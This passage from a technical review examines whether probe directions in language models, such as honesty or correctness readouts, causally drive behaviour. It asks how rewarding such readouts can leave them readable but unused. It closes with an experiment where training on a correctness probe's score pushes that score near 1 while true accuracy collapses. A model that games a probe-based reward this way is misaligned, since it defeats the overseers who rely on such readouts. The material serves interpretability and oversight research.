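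$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each vector $d_i$ is a feature, and $f_i$, which is usually zero, is how active that feature is on the current input. The list here had 16,384 features, and many in such lists correspond to recognizable concepts. The probe's score splits into one contribution per feature, $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features separately by the probe's weight on each feature, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and by the gradient, which is how much a tiny change in $f_i$ would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but only weakly.

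They then removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists ("shared" features) flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's score changed more when the probe-only features were removed (24%) than when the shared ones were (5%). The model always gave a valid answer, so the flips weren't due to garbled output.

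The gap is smaller in the stricter check, where the researchers chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features.

A comparison of groups of 16 features complicates the picture further:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest contribution to the score | 17.6% | 40% |
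| Shared | 12.1% | 5% |
| Highest probe weight | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The first group came from a method that accounts for both the probe's weight on each feature and how active the feature is. Removing this group changed both the score and the answers the most, so the features that mattered most to the score in practice also affected behavior. The weights alone were misleading because a feature can have a large weight but rarely be active.

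Removing the whole direction also had an effect, flipping 18.1% of answers, although Tiwari and colleagues compared this only with removing random features, not other directions. They conclude that the shared features account for most of the direction's effect, since removing 16 of them flips two thirds as many answers. This conclusion is doubtful, because removing the same 16 features changes the probe's score by only 5%. Removing a feature removes the whole vector $f_i d_i$, including the part perpendicular to the probe's direction, and much of the effect on answers probably comes from that part.

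In a run on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features push the model toward the word "True" whether or not it is the right answer, so the flips also don't look like changes in honesty.

These results come from one layer of one model, and the method doesn't work for every probe. When Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a probe for cheating in code, on Qwen3-8B, the autoencoder's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's score, and removing features barely changed the real probe's predictions. It therefore makes sense to check how much of a rewarded probe's score the reconstruction keeps before using this method on it.

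### Why a good probe can be a poor handle

Probes and interventions also favor different directions for a purely statistical reason. Suppose an activation has two coordinates:

$$x = s + n \qquad y = n$$

Here $s$ is high for honest answers and low for dishonest ones, and $n$ is noise unrelated to honesty. The best probe computes $x - y$, which cancels the noise and leaves $s$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. Honest and dishonest answers have the same average $y$, so the difference between their averages points along $(1, 0)$, 45 degrees from the probe's direction. Steering along the probe's direction lowers $y$ as much as it raises $x$, even though $y$ is unrelated to honesty.

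In general, the best linear probe is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ when both classes vary in the same bell-shaped way. Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class averages, and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within a class. To see which directions work best for which purpose, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of them:

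$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that corrects strongly for noise, and a large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference between averages. The tests covered truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, and steering strength was adjusted so that every direction disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference between averages than the best probe was.

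Probe directions can still have an effect, but stronger directions usually exist nearby. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) avoided some of the weakness by restricting probes to directions with a large influence on later computation, which improved steering considerably and lowered median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. But if the reward comes from an ordinary trained probe, a weak effect along $w$ and a stronger one along $\Delta\mu$ may be normal before training, so finding the same pattern afterwards is not a sign of damage.

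### The right information at the wrong place

Whether information has an effect also depends on where it is in the network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies an image transformer that counts black shapes. The model cuts the image into patches and gives each one a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the model takes its answer from CLS after the last of 12 layers.

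Huang and Chang patched whole activations between images with different counts and trained probes to predict the count from single tokens. In the final layers, a probe on a token that contained a shape was over 90% accurate, but patching that token had no effect on the answer. A probe on the CLS token reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching CLS changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still adding information to CLS in the middle layers and no longer draws on the shape tokens by the end. At the output of the last layer, the architecture guarantees that the shape tokens have no effect, because no later layer can carry their contents to CLS.

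The opposite mismatch also occurred in the middle layers, where the probe recovered little about the count from a shape's token. When the researchers took that token from an image with two shapes and patched it into an image with one, the answer still changed from 1 to 2. A weak readout therefore doesn't prove that a location has no causal role. However, the two methods don't test quite the same thing, because patching replaced the whole activation, while the probe was a linear classifier trained on only about 750 images.

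*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found a similar result in the language model Gemma-2-2B. Factual concepts were present at layer 15, but steering there had no effect. Steering worked only at late layers, where the concepts lined up with the model's output.

If a reward uses the honesty readout at the last token of a finished answer, editing the activation there can't change the answer, because the model has already written it. Even if that readout is accurate, a causal test has to intervene at earlier tokens, where the direction may be harder to read or may represent something else.

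### Directions with an unexpected effect

Some directions affect behavior, but not in the way their label suggests. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied Pythia-160M, a small model with published checkpoints from throughout training. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". At training step 2,000, it chose the correct name over the repeated one only 31.7% of the time.

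A linear decoder could detect from the activation at the second "John" whether the name had appeared before. If the decoder's direction caused the model to prefer the repeated name, removing it should have raised accuracy. Instead, when Dahiya and Blondin removed it, accuracy fell to 29.0%, and it fell further, to 23.0%, as they subtracted up to four times as much. The first drop was only about 8 of 300 answers, but the model's preference shifted further toward the repeated name at every strength tested. Removing random directions, or a direction fitted to shuffled labels, had almost no effect.

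The direction thus had a small causal effect, but it helped the model rather than causing the error. The researchers traced the error to a set of attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that copied the repeated name to the output. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without repetition increased the model's preference for the right name.

They also found that a causal role can reverse during ordinary training. Replacing the whole activation at the second "John" helped the model at step 2,000 but hurt it badly at the end of training. Training did not reward a readout in this case or in OLMo-3, where steering scores fell.

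*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* describes a case where steering changed a few answers but showed no useful tendency to correct them. Its 3-million-parameter model solved an arithmetic puzzle by combining six numbers to reach a target, backtracking when it got stuck. By the end of an attempt, a probe could predict whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers steered the model on 256 problems using probe directions, differences between average activations, and vectors optimized to make correct answers likelier. In one comparison of settings, the optimized vectors did best, fixing 5 answers and spoiling 3. Probe directions applied across all 22 attention heads fixed 3 and spoiled 7.

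A net gain of 2 answers in 256 is 0.8 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from −1.4 to +2.9, so the data rule out a large benefit for that setting. Steering along these directions did change the length of attempts and how often the model backtracked. Perhaps the directions record how the attempt is going. If so, raising the readout wouldn't supply the missing step, but lowering it might make the model backtrack more often. The study measured backtracking too, but found no consistent pattern.

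*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar case in decisions about money. A direction in a Gemma model's activations shows whether a gain or loss is settled or still on paper, but steering along that direction doesn't reliably change how much risk the model takes.

### Can a cheaper measurement replace the intervention?

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a direction's causal role from its geometry, using questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 of Gemma 2-2B-it onward, a probe separated invented names from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, but the model still made up an answer about 70% of the time. Adding the difference between the average activations for the two groups to the activation made the model refuse less often, the opposite of the desired effect.

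They then measured the angle between directions that detect invented names and a direction that produces refusals. They computed the refusal direction from the output weights, which hold one vector for each word, by averaging the vectors for words that open a refusal, such as "cannot", and subtracting the average for words that open a compliant answer, such as "Yes". They built one detecting direction the same way, from cautious and confident opening words. Across four models, its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12 to 0.20, or 78 to 83 degrees. Another detecting direction, the difference between averages in Gemma, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

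Galeone and colleagues regard the positive values as a small but real signal, because two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. But the word lists for the two contrasts overlap. "I" and "The" are each on the same side in both contrasts, and "It" is on opposite sides. If the word vectors were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The directions are far apart, but the consistency across models may mostly reflect the use of the same lists.

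The angle also failed to predict which behaviors steering could change. A direction from the output weights both controlled and detected whether the model wrapped its JSON output in code markers. Yet the difference-between-averages direction for the same behavior was nearly perpendicular to it, much as with invented names. The two detectors of invented names were also nearly perpendicular to each other, so there is no single "detecting direction" whose angle one could check.

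Probe accuracy does not reliably predict whether steering will work. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that the link they report between probe quality and causal role helps explain steering failures in other studies, but it can't explain a failure where the probe's AUROC was 1.000. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a study of speech recognition models, the layers with better probes tended to be better for steering in one setup (a rank correlation of 0.64), but in another the correlation was zero. Accuracy can help researchers decide where to look first, but they still have to run the intervention.

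### Testing the direction before rewarding it

These studies don't measure how often an accurate direction lacks a causal role, because many of them were designed to show that this can happen. But they confirm that researchers need to test whether a direction has a causal role before rewarding it. Without that test, a null result afterwards doesn't show that the direction lost its causal role, because it may never have had one.

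The effect measured before training also limits how large a loss the experiment could find. Suppose ablation lowers the rate of honest answers by 1 point more than the controls do, with an interval from a 3-point fall to a 1-point rise. Losing that effect entirely would then be a loss of about 3 points at most, so an experiment that can detect only changes of 5 points or more would not be worth running. It would be better to reward another direction with a similar AUROC and a clearer effect, or to measure a different behavior.

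Choosing the direction with the strongest measured effect tends to overstate that effect. If ten candidates each lower honesty by exactly 5 points, and their effects are measured with independent errors and a standard error of 2 points, the strongest will appear, on average, to lower it by about 8. If training then leaves the effect unchanged, a new measurement will show about 5, and the researchers will wrongly report a loss of 3 points. To avoid this, they can choose the direction on one set of prompts and measure its starting effect on another. Dahiya and Blondin did this with their attention heads, fixing the selection before measuring its effect on new names and sentence templates.

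## How training can leave a signal readable but unused

Even if an ablation before training shows that a model's honesty depends on the honesty direction, training on the readout can end that dependence. This is because the reward depends on what the model writes, which many different internal computations can produce. If the activation holds the concept in two places, the reward does not favor later layers reading one over the other.

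### Two copies of one signal

Take an activation with two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, that both equal the concept value $z$, which is $+1$ in honest cases and $-1$ in dishonest ones. (In the earlier formula for $s$, $a$ was a weight. Here it is a coordinate.) The readout is $a$. The later layers compute a behavior score

$$y = w\,a + (2-w)\,b$$

and the model answers honestly when $y$ is above zero. On every normal input $a = b = z$, so $y = 2z$ whatever the value of $w$. The readout, the reward and the behavior are all the same at $w = 2$ as at $w = 0$.

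Interventions on $a$ tell these models apart. Ablation sets $a$ to zero and leaves $y = (2-w)z$, which removes a fraction $w/2$ of the score. Steering adds $\alpha$ to $a$ and changes $y$ by $w\alpha$. For an honest case, where $z = 1$:

| $w$ | Normal score | Score after ablating $a$ | Score after steering $a$ from $+1$ to $-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

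At $w = 2$, steering turns the honest answer into a dishonest one. At $w = 1$, it leaves neither answer favored, and at $w = 0$, it has no effect. A probe on $a$ has an AUROC of 1 in all three cases.

Gradient training on this reward doesn't push $w$ in either direction. The score can be written as $y = w_a a + w_b b$, with separate weights for the two copies. For any loss $L$ computed from $y$, the gradient is $L'(y)\,a$ for $w_a$ and $L'(y)\,b$ for $w_b$. Since $a = b$, both weights always change by the same amount, and their difference stays constant.

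Something else must then determine how the weight is split, and several parts of ordinary training could do so. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. As long as training holds the sum of the two weights at 2, decay favors the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is 1 and 1 (the squares sum to 2, against 4 for the pair 2 and 0). It would therefore move a model from $w = 2$ toward $w = 1$ and halve the effect of ablation, without changing behavior on normal inputs. Real copies also differ a little. If $b$ is slightly better at predicting which answers will score well, training can move most of the weight to it.

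Refitting the direction would hide the change. The difference between the average honest and dishonest activations points equally along $a$ and $b$. Ablating this diagonal direction sets both coordinates to zero, so $y = 0$ for every $w$. The model depends on the concept throughout, and only a test along $a$ shows whether it still depends on the coordinate that supplied the reward.

### How real networks break the tie

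When two features predict a label equally well, trained networks tend to favor one. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained image classifiers on pictures in which two features, such as color and shape, each predicted the label perfectly. Color was always easier to decode from the trained network than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The ranking was the same in untrained networks, so the features that were easier to decode at the start seem to have had an advantage. The experiment did not test whether the networks used the features that could be decoded from them.

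Fel and colleagues came closer to measuring whether a model uses a signal. They studied an image model that classified birds as land birds or water birds. In all 2,066 training pictures, land birds appeared on land and water birds on water, so a model could classify every picture correctly from either the bird or the background. The test set showed both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. After ordinary training, the model was 51.6% accurate on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

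They then estimated a background direction $v$ from 64 birds pictured on both backgrounds, and tried penalties on how much the class score $s$ responded to it. Worst-case accuracy rose to between 93% and 97.7%. Under three of the penalties, the background could still be read almost perfectly from the original direction, even though the model had largely stopped using it.

Other penalties made the background hard to read at all. The reason lies in what they penalize. One that preserved the readout uses only the sensitivity of the class score to the direction:

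$$(\nabla s \cdot v)^2$$

One that destroyed it also multiplies by the amount of the concept in the activation $z$:

$$\big((\nabla s \cdot v)(v \cdot z)\big)^2$$

The model can reduce the second expression to zero by no longer encoding the background, even if the class score would still respond to it. In both cases, the researchers deliberately trained the model to ignore a feature. The experiment therefore shows that a network can keep a readable signal without using it, but not how often rewarding that signal has this effect.

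Fel and colleagues also examined what happens when a direction is blocked while the task still rewards the concept. In a two-layer linear network, they projected out the direction that encoded an unwanted feature and continued training. No gradient reached the old encoding, so it stayed unchanged. A new encoding grew in the remaining space, along the direction that the output layer already read. The correlation between the feature and what the output layer received along that direction rose from 0.02 to 0.61. A probe placed before the projection could therefore have read the old encoding throughout, while the output came to depend on the new one. Rewarding a readout doesn't block its direction, but the example shows that a causal role can move to a new encoding without changing the original signal.

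Training can also make a model depend on a signal. Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, reserved 16 of the 3,072 residual-stream dimensions in Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. They trained the model to write flags there indicating whether its text involved dogs, cats, animals, food or programming. The other 3,056 dimensions had ample room for the same information, so the model could have left the flags unused. But when Ye and Cui forced the dog and animal flags on and asked for a funny story, the model wrote about a dog. With the animal flag on and the dog flag off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel.

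The topic information outside the 16 flag dimensions also became weaker. Before training, probes on all dimensions detected the five topics with an average accuracy of 82.3%. After training, probes that excluded the flag dimensions reached 71.9%. For finance, which had no flag, accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%.

Ye and Cui attribute this to efficiency, arguing that a second copy wastes space once a reliable one exists. But in the first stage of training, they inserted the correct flags at every layer while the model learned to write the texts. The inserted flags were more reliable than anything the model could compute, so using them improved its predictions. In the two-coordinate example, this corresponds to making $a$ more reliable than $b$ and rewarding $y$ for being right. A reward on the readout alone gives the model no such incentive to use the signal.

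Ordinary pretraining may also leave a signal readable but largely unused. In *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a variable's expression along a probe direction grew up to 57-fold during pretraining, while its causal effect stayed below 0.11% of that expression.

### A world where the answer is known

With natural text, nobody knows exactly what information a model should hold, so it is hard to tell whether training destroyed some of it or only changed how the model uses it. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training small networks on artificial sequences whose statistics they had designed.

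A hidden Markov model generates each sequence. Its state, which the network never sees, changes at random from step to step, and each token depends only on the current state. In the main experiment, the state has a task part and a nuisance part, each with three values. Each token combines one of three task symbols with one of two nuisance symbols, giving six tokens, such as A1, A2 and B1. To predict the next token well, a network has to track the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

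At certain points the network must respond to a query with a token. It earns a reward of 1 if the token's letter matches the hidden task value, and 0 otherwise. A1 and A2 always earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't depend on the nuisance part. The pretrained network does use the nuisance part, to predict whether A1 or A2 is more likely to come next. Li and colleagues could therefore calculate in advance which information was useful for predicting tokens but not for earning reward.

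They divided this nuisance information into a next-token-visible part, which affects the prediction of the next token, and a next-token-invisible part, which matters only for later tokens. As an example of invisible information, suppose nuisance state 1 emits symbol 1 with 95% probability, state 2 emits symbol 2 with the same probability, and state 3 emits either symbol equally often. Symbol 1 then has a 50% chance of coming next under a 50/50 belief between states 1 and 2, and also under certainty about state 3. But once symbol 1 appears, the 50/50 belief becomes 95% confidence that the state was 1, while certainty about state 3 doesn't change.

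The networks were four-layer transformers, along with some recurrent networks, which carry a single state forward from token to token. Li and colleagues pretrained them until their predictions were almost optimal, then trained them further on the query task and measured three things:

| Measure | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ | Is the information still represented? | Fit a new linear probe and measure how well it predicts the belief on held-out sequences |
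| $U$ | Does the decision still use it? | Swap paired histories and measure how much the decision changes |
| $A$ | How much space does it occupy? | Compute its share of the variance in the activations |

Each number is a ratio to its value in the pretrained network, so 1 means no change. Li and colleagues call information *erased* if $R$ falls, *rerouted* if $R$ holds but $U$ falls, and *rescaled* if $R$ and $U$ hold but $A$ falls. In a rerouted network, a probe can still read the information, but the decision no longer depends on it.

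The measure of use needs no probe. Li and colleagues built pairs of histories ("twins") with identical task symbols and different nuisance symbols, such as A1 B1 B2 and A2 B2 B2. The two imply the same belief about the task value, so any difference in the network's decision comes from the nuisance information. If $\ell(h)$ is the list of log-probabilities that the network gives to its possible answers after history $h$, with their mean subtracted, the response to a swap is

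$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \ell(h) - \ell(h') \rVert$$

averaged over 4,096 pairs, and $U$ is this number divided by its value in the pretrained network. Because the swap changes the input itself, it captures use through any pathway and doesn't depend on having found the right direction. For honesty, researchers would need pairs of prompts that differ in nothing else relevant to the answer, which are much harder to write.

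### What a penalty toward the original policy protects

Many training methods subtract a penalty from the reward when the model departs from its original policy, meaning the probabilities it gives to its possible answers. The objective is

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers the trained model gives. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different.

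For a positive $\beta$, the best possible policy multiplies each original probability by a factor that depends only on the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers under this formula. The normalizing constant cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

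If the two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero and their log-odds don't change, because changing them would increase the penalty without increasing the reward.

Suppose the original model names A1 with probability 0.6, A2 with 0.2 and B1 with 0.2, and the correct letter is A. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy gives them probabilities of about 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03. The wrong answer has almost disappeared, but A1 is still three times as likely as A2. If a twin history had made A2 three times as likely as A1 under the original model, the new policy would keep that ratio too, which it can only do by continuing to use the nuisance information.

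*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at $\beta = 0$ the objective no longer depends on the original model. A model that always names A1, or picks between A1 and A2 at random, then gets the same reward as the original mixture. Training with $\beta = 0$ is common, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several studies that report better performance without the penalty.

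The guarantee is narrower for a reward read from activations, because a readout is a continuous number and two answers rarely earn exactly the same reward. At $\beta = 0.02$, a difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by $e^5$, or about 150. Prasad and colleagues used this penalty weight in the hallucination experiment, but their code also rescaled the rewards, so the calculation doesn't carry over directly. They also replaced the reference with the current model after 192 of the 360 steps. From then on, the penalty kept the model near a partly trained version of itself and did nothing to restore what training had already changed.

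The penalty also doesn't determine $w$ in the two-coordinate example. It compares output probabilities on normal inputs, which are the same for every $w$, so a model could move all its weight from $a$ to $b$ without increasing the penalty. The penalty preserves the dependence of behavior on the information, whichever copy supplies it.

Li and colleagues found evidence that the encoding moves. In their networks with a penalty of $\beta = 0.04$, the encoding of the nuisance information rotated by 20 to 77 degrees in the residual stream. Swapping the component between twins in the original subspace reproduced 78 to 88% of the effect of a full swap, compared with 94 to 97% in a refitted subspace. Probes fitted before training failed on the trained networks, although these networks still contained and used the information.

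### What post-training did to the nuisance information

These are the results for the transformers in the main world. Ranges cover several training methods, and the last two rows come from single runs ten times as long as the others.

| Training | $R$, visible part | $R$, invisible part | $U$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| With penalty, $\beta = 0.04$ | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
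| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Supervised, long weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| $\beta = 0.04$, long weight decay | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

In the first four rows, $R$ for the visible part stays between 0.97 and 1.00 while $U$ ranges from 0.15 to 1.00. A probe on the visible part would not have shown that use had fallen.

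The clearest comparison is between supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and reinforcement learning at $\beta = 1$. They reached almost the same reward, 0.693 and 0.691, but $U$ was 0.15 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.00 after reinforcement learning. The difference came from how each method affected the choice between equally good answers, such as A1 and A2. The supervised examples came from a demonstrator who knew the letter and ignored the nuisance information in the history when choosing between such answers, and networks trained on those examples learned to ignore it too. In reinforcement learning, the penalty preserved the original model's way of choosing, which did use that information.

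The loss also depended on the task. After supervised fine-tuning, the networks responded to swapped twins at 56% of the original strength when they predicted the next token, but at 15% when they answered a query. Researchers who tested only next-token prediction would have underestimated the change in how the networks answered queries, which was the behavior they cared about.

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning made the networks settle on one token per letter, almost regardless of the history. Li and colleagues count this as rerouting too, even though $U$ stayed above one half because it is computed from log-probabilities. In one set of runs, training multiplied the original log-odds between A1 and A2 by 0.43 and added about 4.6 in favor of one of them. If the original network gave the favored token 20% after one history and 80% after its twin, the trained network gives it about 98%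 and 99%. The nuisance information still moves the log-odds by almost half as much as before, but it hardly ever changes the answer. Log-odds are good for detecting whether a connection survives, as in the earlier comparison of checkpoints, but they can overstate how much it affects the model's behavior.

The choice of token was largely settled before this training began. Li and colleagues repeated the runs with eight random seeds for each of three pretrained networks, using two training methods. In 17 of 18 combinations of network, letter and method, all eight seeds ended up with the same token. It often differed from the token the original network preferred on average. They traced the collapse to features that many histories share. An update that favors A1 after one history also favors it after others, so a small initial asymmetry grows. The collapse disappeared when they trained only the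 output layer.

The penalty strength needed to prevent this depends on the method. For GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, the threshold was a $\beta$ above 0.003 and no higher than 0.02. Networks collapsed onto one token below the threshold and kept their original preferences above it. $R$ for the invisible part and $A$ changed only gradually across this range, so neither would have revealed the switch. Published training recipes have used values on both sides of the threshold, including 0.04, 0.001 and, in most recent recipes, zero. The threshold probably won't be the same for large models, since it comes from small networks with a reward of 0 or 1.

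Erasure was rare, and to produce it Li and colleagues applied strong weight decay for 50,000 steps instead of the usual 5,000. Under supervised fine-tuning, $R$ for the invisible part fell to 0.69 after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 at the end. The visible part remained largely readable, at 0.90. With the same weight decay and a penalty of $\beta = 0.04$, networks kept nearly all of the visible part and 64% of the invisible part. The invisible part was vulnerable because the decision did not need it to increase the reward or reduce the penalty.

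Rerouting in recurrent networks meant that the invisible part lost its role in how the network updated its beliefs, as well as in its answers to queries. After supervised fine-tuning, more than half of the invisible part was still decodable from the network's running state at ordinary positions. But when Li and colleagues exchanged that part between twins and let the network continue, its later predictions changed only about 1% as much as they had before fine-tuning.

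### Rescaling can look like loss

In almost every row of the table, $A$ fell much further than $R$. The information accounted for less of the variance but was still readable. This can happen without any loss. In the two-coordinate example, shrinking $a$ to a tenth of its size and multiplying its weight by ten leaves the score $y$ and the effect of ablating $a$ unchanged on every input, but makes the variance along $a$ a hundred times smaller.

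Li and colleagues prove more generally that if a network computes $g(x)$ from an activation $x$, it can instead represent $Gx$, for any invertible matrix $G$, and apply $g \circ G^{-1}$ to it. This can distribute the variance across directions in almost any way without changing the output, the response to corresponding patches or the accuracy of an unrestricted linear probe. In a trained network, they scaled the nuisance component by 0.1 and compensated for the scaling afterwards. The component's share of the variance fell by a factor of 20 to 100, but neither probe accuracy nor the effect of patching changed.

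Ridge regression, a common way to fit a probe, penalizes large weights, so it can make a signal that has only been scaled down look lost. Li and colleagues took an exact representation of the belief state, scaled the nuisance component by 0.03 and compensated in the later computation. An ordinary least-squares probe predicted the nuisance belief as well as before ($R^2 = 0.954$). A ridge probe's $R^2$ fell to 0.139, because reading the smaller signal takes weights about 33 times as large. Researchers comparing checkpoints can avoid the problem by rescaling the activations to unit variance in every direction and fitting the probe without a weight penalty, as Li and colleagues did.

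Steering has a similar problem. In the rescaled version of the two-coordinate example, adding the same $\alpha$ to $a$ moves $y$ ten times as far as before, so the direction seems to have gained influence, even though ablation has the same effect as before. Steering also has the same effect as before when $\alpha$ is measured as a dose, relative to the new standard deviation along $a$. It is therefore worth comparing checkpoints at the same dose as well as the same $\alpha$.

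Rescaling makes later training harder. Li and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a new output layer to a task that needed the nuisance information. The new layer came close to the best possible reward in 154 to 244 steps on the pretrained networks, but failed to do so in 2,000 steps after supervised fine-tuning, although the information was still linearly readable. Getting a model to use a direction again may therefore be slow, even if a probe can still read it.

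### The same experiment in Qwen3

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. Each model read a long stream of letters, drawn from a set of six and generated by the same hidden Markov model, and inferred the pattern from context alone. The researchers then used GRPO to reward each model for naming a letter from the correct class of two, with the model's own predictions as the original policy.

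With $\beta$ at 0.3 or above, the log-odds between equally rewarded letters returned to within 8% of their original values in 1,000 steps. At $\beta = 0.04$, they first grew six- to ninefold. When Li and colleagues continued one of these runs, the log-odds returned only after 4,000 to 10,000 steps. A test early in training could have measured log-odds far from their final values.

Without the penalty, the log-odds grew ten- to twentyfold and stayed at that level. After a fifteenfold increase, a model that had preferred one letter over its equal by 60 to 40 would prefer it by more than 99 to 1. The nuisance information therefore influenced the choice of letter far more, the opposite of what happened in the small transformers. Both kinds of model kept their original preferences only under a strong enough penalty. Li and colleagues could not explain why the preferences shifted in opposite directions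 without it. They ruled out differences in training length and in which weights they trained, and suggest that the language model amplifies a computation it already performs.

Their other evidence from language models comes from three pairs of released base and post-trained Qwen checkpoints. Post-training changed the $R^2$ for decoding the belief state by at most 0.05, and steering along the probed directions still moved the predictions. But the activations in the later layers became more compressed, with 12 to 19% fewer effective dimensions. These tests also used artificial sequences, so they don't show how large these effects would be in post-training on natural tasks.

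The study's main limit, for a rewarded direction, is that it tracks information that doesn't affect the reward. The reward did depend on the letter's class, so the class had to keep influencing the decision for the network to earn any reward. A rewarded readout is like the class in this respect, but the reward doesn't determine which copy of the information the model uses. Li and colleagues did not set up two copies of the rewarded information and test one of them. Their measure of use couldn't have distinguished the copies either. In the two-coordinate example, swapping an honest input for a dishonest one flips $a$ and $b$ together, so $U$ would equal 1 whether $w$ was 2 or 0.

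## Rewarded directions tested before and after training

In a Stanford course report, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) rewarded the readout of a correctness probe and steered along the probe's direction before and after that training. They conclude that the direction had no causal effect before training and gained one during it. Their data are too noisy to establish this, and a different measure of behavior would have tested the direction better.

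### A probe for correct arithmetic

The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and an arithmetic task called Countdown. Each problem gives three or four small integers and a target, and the model has to write an equation that uses each integer once to reach the target. For example, it can make 62 from 97, 11 and 46 by writing 97 − 46 + 11. A short program, the verifier, gives a score of 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 if it finds no equation.

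Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a version of the model already fine-tuned on worked examples for 100 more steps, using the verifier's score as the reward. Its first-try solve rate on 50 test problems rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. This outcome-trained model is the "before" checkpoint in the steering test.

The model writes its reasoning, then an end-of-reasoning marker, then its answer. The probe is a logistic regression that reads the layer 16 activation at that marker and predicts whether the answer will be right. Its AUROC was 0.98 on 406 new problems, up from 0.90 before the outcome training. At random positions inside the reasoning, a probe reached only 0.56. Picking the attempt that the probe scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

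### Training on the probe's score

Yeung and Ramaswamy then replaced the verifier's score with the probe's estimated probability that the answer was correct. They still recorded the verifier's grades but no longer used them in training. Run A started from the outcome-trained model, whose answers had supplied the probe's training data. Run B started from the earlier fine-tuned model.

The researchers took the activations from a frozen copy of the model, which they replaced with the latest checkpoint at every round. No gradient passed through the readout, but the score of a given text could still drift because the copy changed between rounds.

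| Step | Run A: probe score | Run A: verifier | Run B: probe score | Run B: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

In run A, accuracy held up for about 40 steps and then fell as the probe score approached 1. In run B, the two separated almost at once. A separate evaluation counted how often the first answer was right, and there the fall was larger, from 55.0% to 23.6% in run A and from 29.0% to 7.3% in run B. (The verifier's 0.1 for wrong but readable equations may explain why the figures logged during training are higher.)

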